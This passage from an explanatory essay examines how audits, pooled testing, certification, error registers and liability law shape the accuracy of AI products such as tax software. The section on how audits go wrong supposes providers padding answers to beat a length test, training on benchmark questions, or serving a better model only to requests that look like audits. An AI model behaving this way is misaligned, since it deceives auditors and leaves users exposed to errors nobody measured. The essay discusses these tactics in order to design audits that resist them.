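| $2,000 | 4.2% | 0.48% | $5.17 | $9.67 |
| $20,000 | 0.42% | 0.50% | $5.02 | $9.97 |

The vendor makes the effort every time in all three rows, so the error rate stays at 0.5%. As audits become rarer, preparers save money, but clients lose more because the auditor corrects fewer errors. Rare audits with big penalties can make a developer careful, but they don't replace the protection that checking gives the client.

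In Saig and colleagues' model, the user pays the AI provider for good results instead of fining it for bad ones. If nothing limits the payments, a user who can commit to random inspections can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment when an inspection goes well. Inspection costs shrink towards zero, but the promised payments become unrealistically large. The researchers therefore consider contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the payment, and others in which the user can't commit to a rate of inspection. Large fines are also limited in practice, since a small vendor might go bankrupt or contest every finding in court.

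A cheap first test can also show which outputs are worth an expensive check. Saig and colleagues calculated the best contract for a user who wants good answers from one of three OpenAI models but can't see which model the provider uses. The user can check for free whether an answer is longer than 250 characters, and a more expensive test has a human compare it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the user pays the provider 3 cents for a long answer without checking further. The user sends each short answer for human comparison and pays 47 cents if it wins. If a good answer is worth $2, the user keeps an average of $1.00, which is 14% more than under the best contract without this second step.

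The provider in that calculation can only choose between models. A real provider could also pad its answers to pass the length test, so auditors would need a first test that is harder to game.

### One audit for many users

Preparers who each test the same software repeat one another's work, so sharing one audit would save them money. Suppose 1,000 preparers each use the software for 300 returns a year. An auditor who checks 200 of those 300,000 returns would find an average of 0.8 errors if the vendor always made the effort, and eight if it never did. The audit would cost $1,600, or $1.60 per preparer. If every preparer ran her own test of 200 returns, the total cost would be $1.6 million.

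The auditor could fail the vendor if it found four or more errors. A careful vendor would then fail less than 1% of the time, and one that never made the effort would fail 96% of the time. Skipping all effort saves the vendor $900,000 a year, so a penalty of $950,000 for failing is just enough to prevent it.

However, under this rule the vendor can still profit by skipping the effort on some returns. Skipping it on a tenth of them would save $90,000 and raise the vendor's chance of failing only to about 7%, which would cost it about $56,000 more on average. A penalty of slightly more than $125,000 for each error found in the sample would make skipping the effort unprofitable on any share of returns. But the total penalty would depend heavily on luck. A careful vendor would pay about $100,000 in an average year, but $375,000 if the auditor happened to find three errors in the sample.

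Someone still has to pay for the audit, even if it is cheap. Preparers could also free-ride on each other's contributions, so voluntary funding may fall short. A levy on every subscription would prevent this, and in this example just over half a cent per return would cover the checks. An insurer that pays for preparers' mistakes might also fund the audit, since the audit would reduce its claims.

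### How audits can go wrong

If the vendor hires and pays the auditor, the auditor may be reluctant to report bad news. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). False reports that a factory met the pollution standard fell by 80%, and the factories reduced their emissions. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

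This is encouraging evidence for pooled audits because both the auditors and the factories responded. But rechecking a legal summary can be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because two experts may disagree about whether the summary is misleading.

A developer can also train its system on the test. Scale AI's *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared scores on a popular set of maths questions with scores on new questions of similar difficulty. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new questions, though the leading models showed little sign of this. Keeping questions secret helps until the developer sees them, which may happen as soon as the auditor sends them to the developer's servers.

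Even a secret test fails if the system can detect it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. An AI provider could similarly use its best model for requests that look like an audit and a cheaper one for the rest. An auditor can prevent this by checking a sample of the outputs that ordinary customers have already received. For tax returns or medical records, the auditor would need the customers' permission and would have to protect their data carefully.

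Finally, an accurate average may mislead a particular user. Suppose the software's error rate is 3.2% on the tenth of returns that involve foreign income and 0.2% on the rest. The average is 0.5%, so a preparer who sees only the average will stop checking. If she specialises in foreign income, uncaught errors will cost her $32 a return, whereas checking would cut her cost to $14.40. She needs a separate error rate for foreign-income returns.

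### Making accuracy visible to customers

An audit can work without penalties if the auditor publishes the results and customers use them. A vendor with many errors then loses business even if no preparer has caught one. Certification is a simpler version, in which buyers learn that a product has met a standard.

Truthful certificates can still fail to encourage investment in more reliable AI. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a firm can pay to certify its more reliable AI system, but only some users understand the certificate. In the earlier example, 30% of users recognised the gain in reliability, and the firm had no reason to spend anything on developing the better system.

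Now let the firm pay to inform more users, at a cost that rises with the square of the share it adds. If adding 10% of users costs about 17 cents per user in the market, the firm will add exactly that share, and it will spend up to another 17 cents on development. If a standard test halves the cost of certification, the firm will reach 51% of users and spend up to 34 cents on development. Both limits are far below the $3 or more that the reliable system would be worth to society. (The figures apply the paper's formulas to the invented values used earlier.)

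Certification depends on buyers, so the paper compares it with two measures that don't. A minimum standard bans the less reliable system, which makes sense where every use is risky but not where many people want something cheap for trivial tasks. Liability makes unreliable systems more expensive to sell, whether or not buyers understand them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these measures can't simply replace one another.

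### What happened with restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades have long been the favourite example of successful disclosure. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to favour cleaner restaurants, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Paul Simon and colleagues (2005) estimated that admissions fell by 13% in the first year.

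A later paper, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, re-examined the hospital data and found no convincing evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Southern California had suffered a large salmonella outbreak before the grades were introduced, and the end of that outbreak could explain the fall in admissions.

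Grades can also become uninformative to customers. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York, inspectors were so inconsistent that a restaurant's grade was a poor predictor of how clean it would be at the next visit.

So even a simple grade on the front door, based on inspections by public officials, may have done little for health. The higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or restaurants that learned what inspectors looked for. Similarly, a rise in an AI's published accuracy wouldn't prove that users suffer fewer errors. Someone would have to measure the harm separately, as the hospital studies did.

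Published scores can also lead providers to avoid difficult cases. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues found that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led hospitals to select healthier patients, and that sicker patients did worse. A tax system could similarly improve its error rate by refusing complicated returns. An auditor should therefore publish how often a system declines a task as well as how often it gets one wrong.

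### Sharing reports of errors

Users can learn about accuracy with less effort by pooling the errors they already find. Suppose 1,000 preparers handle 25 returns a month each and check one in 20. Of the 1,250 returns they check each month, they would find errors in about five at an error rate of 0.5% and about 50 at a rate of 5%, so a shared register would reveal a serious decline within weeks. At the 5% rate, a preparer on her own would take 20 months on average to find her first error.

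The register also has to record how many returns people checked. Ten reports in a month could come from 2,500 checks of a good system or 250 checks of a bad one. Public lists of court cases with false AI citations don't record how many filings people checked.

People may also hesitate to report an error that makes them look careless. US aviation addresses this by having NASA, not the regulator, collect confidential reports from pilots and others. The regulator generally doesn't fine someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation. Because the reports are voluntary, they can reveal a new hazard but not how common it is. A register for AI errors would have the same limitation unless it also counted the checks that found no errors.

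If a shared report reaches many customers, the vendor faces a larger penalty for each error caught. In the basic inspection game, preparers would eventually respond to that larger penalty by checking less, so a register works better alongside committed audits than in place of them.

### Who pays for an uncaught error?

The main new liability rule for AI is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

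EU countries have to put the directive into their own law, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring them under the new ones. This could matter for AI systems, which developers update often.

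The directive covers death and injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property that people use only professionally and any data they use professionally, even if they also use the data privately. Purely financial losses don't trigger liability, and companies can't claim. The directive therefore wouldn't cover the preparer's $1,000 or the client's $2,000 in penalties if the tax software made a mistake, but a patient may have a claim if diagnostic software misses a tumour. This means it raises the developer's cost of an uncaught error, *H*, mainly for AI that can physically hurt people or damage their belongings.

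Even then, a product that gives a wrong output is defective only if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court could decide that a system with one error in 10,000 meets that standard, and the patient would then bear the harm from that error. The directive does help claimants prove their case, because a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses.

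The directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from its definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar distinction under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer might argue that its answers are information too, while an injured user would reply that the software producing them was defective. The directive doesn't clearly settle which is right.

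In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have gone further by making it easier to claim for harm caused by someone's fault in using or supplying AI. Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, which left such claims to national law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, but the centre-right argued that the existing AI Act was enough.

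The law is less settled outside the EU. The Legal 500 reports that the UK's Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, with a consultation open until January 2027 and a final report expected late that year. De Chiara and colleagues note that in the United States it is unclear whether the law that protects websites from liability for other people's content also protects developers from liability for their AI's false statements.

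Courts have meanwhile been punishing professionals who rely on AI. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief with cases ChatGPT had invented, while OpenAI paid nothing. Clients can suffer too. One lost a trademark suit by default after his lawyer repeatedly filed false citations.

Such fines may still affect developers indirectly, because they give users more reason to check. Suppose the tax authority fined preparers $5,000 for one in 20 uncaught errors. This would add $250 to the average stake and lower the checking threshold from 1% to 0.8%. In the basic inspection game, the vendor would have to cut its error rate to 0.8%. The effect depends on preparers blaming the software and switching vendors when they catch an error.

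A contract can make the supplier pay for losses its AI causes. Microsoft's promise to defend paying customers against copyright claims does this, but a false citation or a wrong tax figure causes a different kind of loss. Other contracts leave the loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and adds that the EU directive won't cover these financial losses.

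| Uncaught error | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| A lawyer files a false citation | The lawyer, through fines and fees, and sometimes the client |
| Tax software causes a financial penalty | The preparer and client, unless a contract or national law moves the cost |
| Defective medical software injures an EU patient | The manufacturer, if the patient's claim succeeds |
| Microsoft's AI output infringes a copyright | Microsoft, if its promise covers the customer |
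| JPMorgan's AI agent loses a client's money | The client, under the bank's terms |

So *H* is probably small for most everyday errors in text and figures. Developers of these products still depend on customers noticing mistakes, or on someone measuring accuracy for them.

### Do new AI laws require accurate answers?

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be appropriately accurate, and their providers have to state the level of accuracy in the instructions. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants and helping judges research the law. The requirements don't generally cover a private lawyer's research tool or a tax preparer's software.

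These duties also do not start until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, the new dates given in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models require testing for large-scale dangers, not for the everyday accuracy of answers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, is narrower still. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This doesn't cover everyday errors, so a developer could comply fully even if its model got one tax return in 20 wrong.

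New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers who use these tools have to publish a yearly comparison of how the tools treat applicants of different sexes and races, but the audits don't have to show whether they pick good employees. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found only 18. Many of the other employers may not have needed one, because the law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools.
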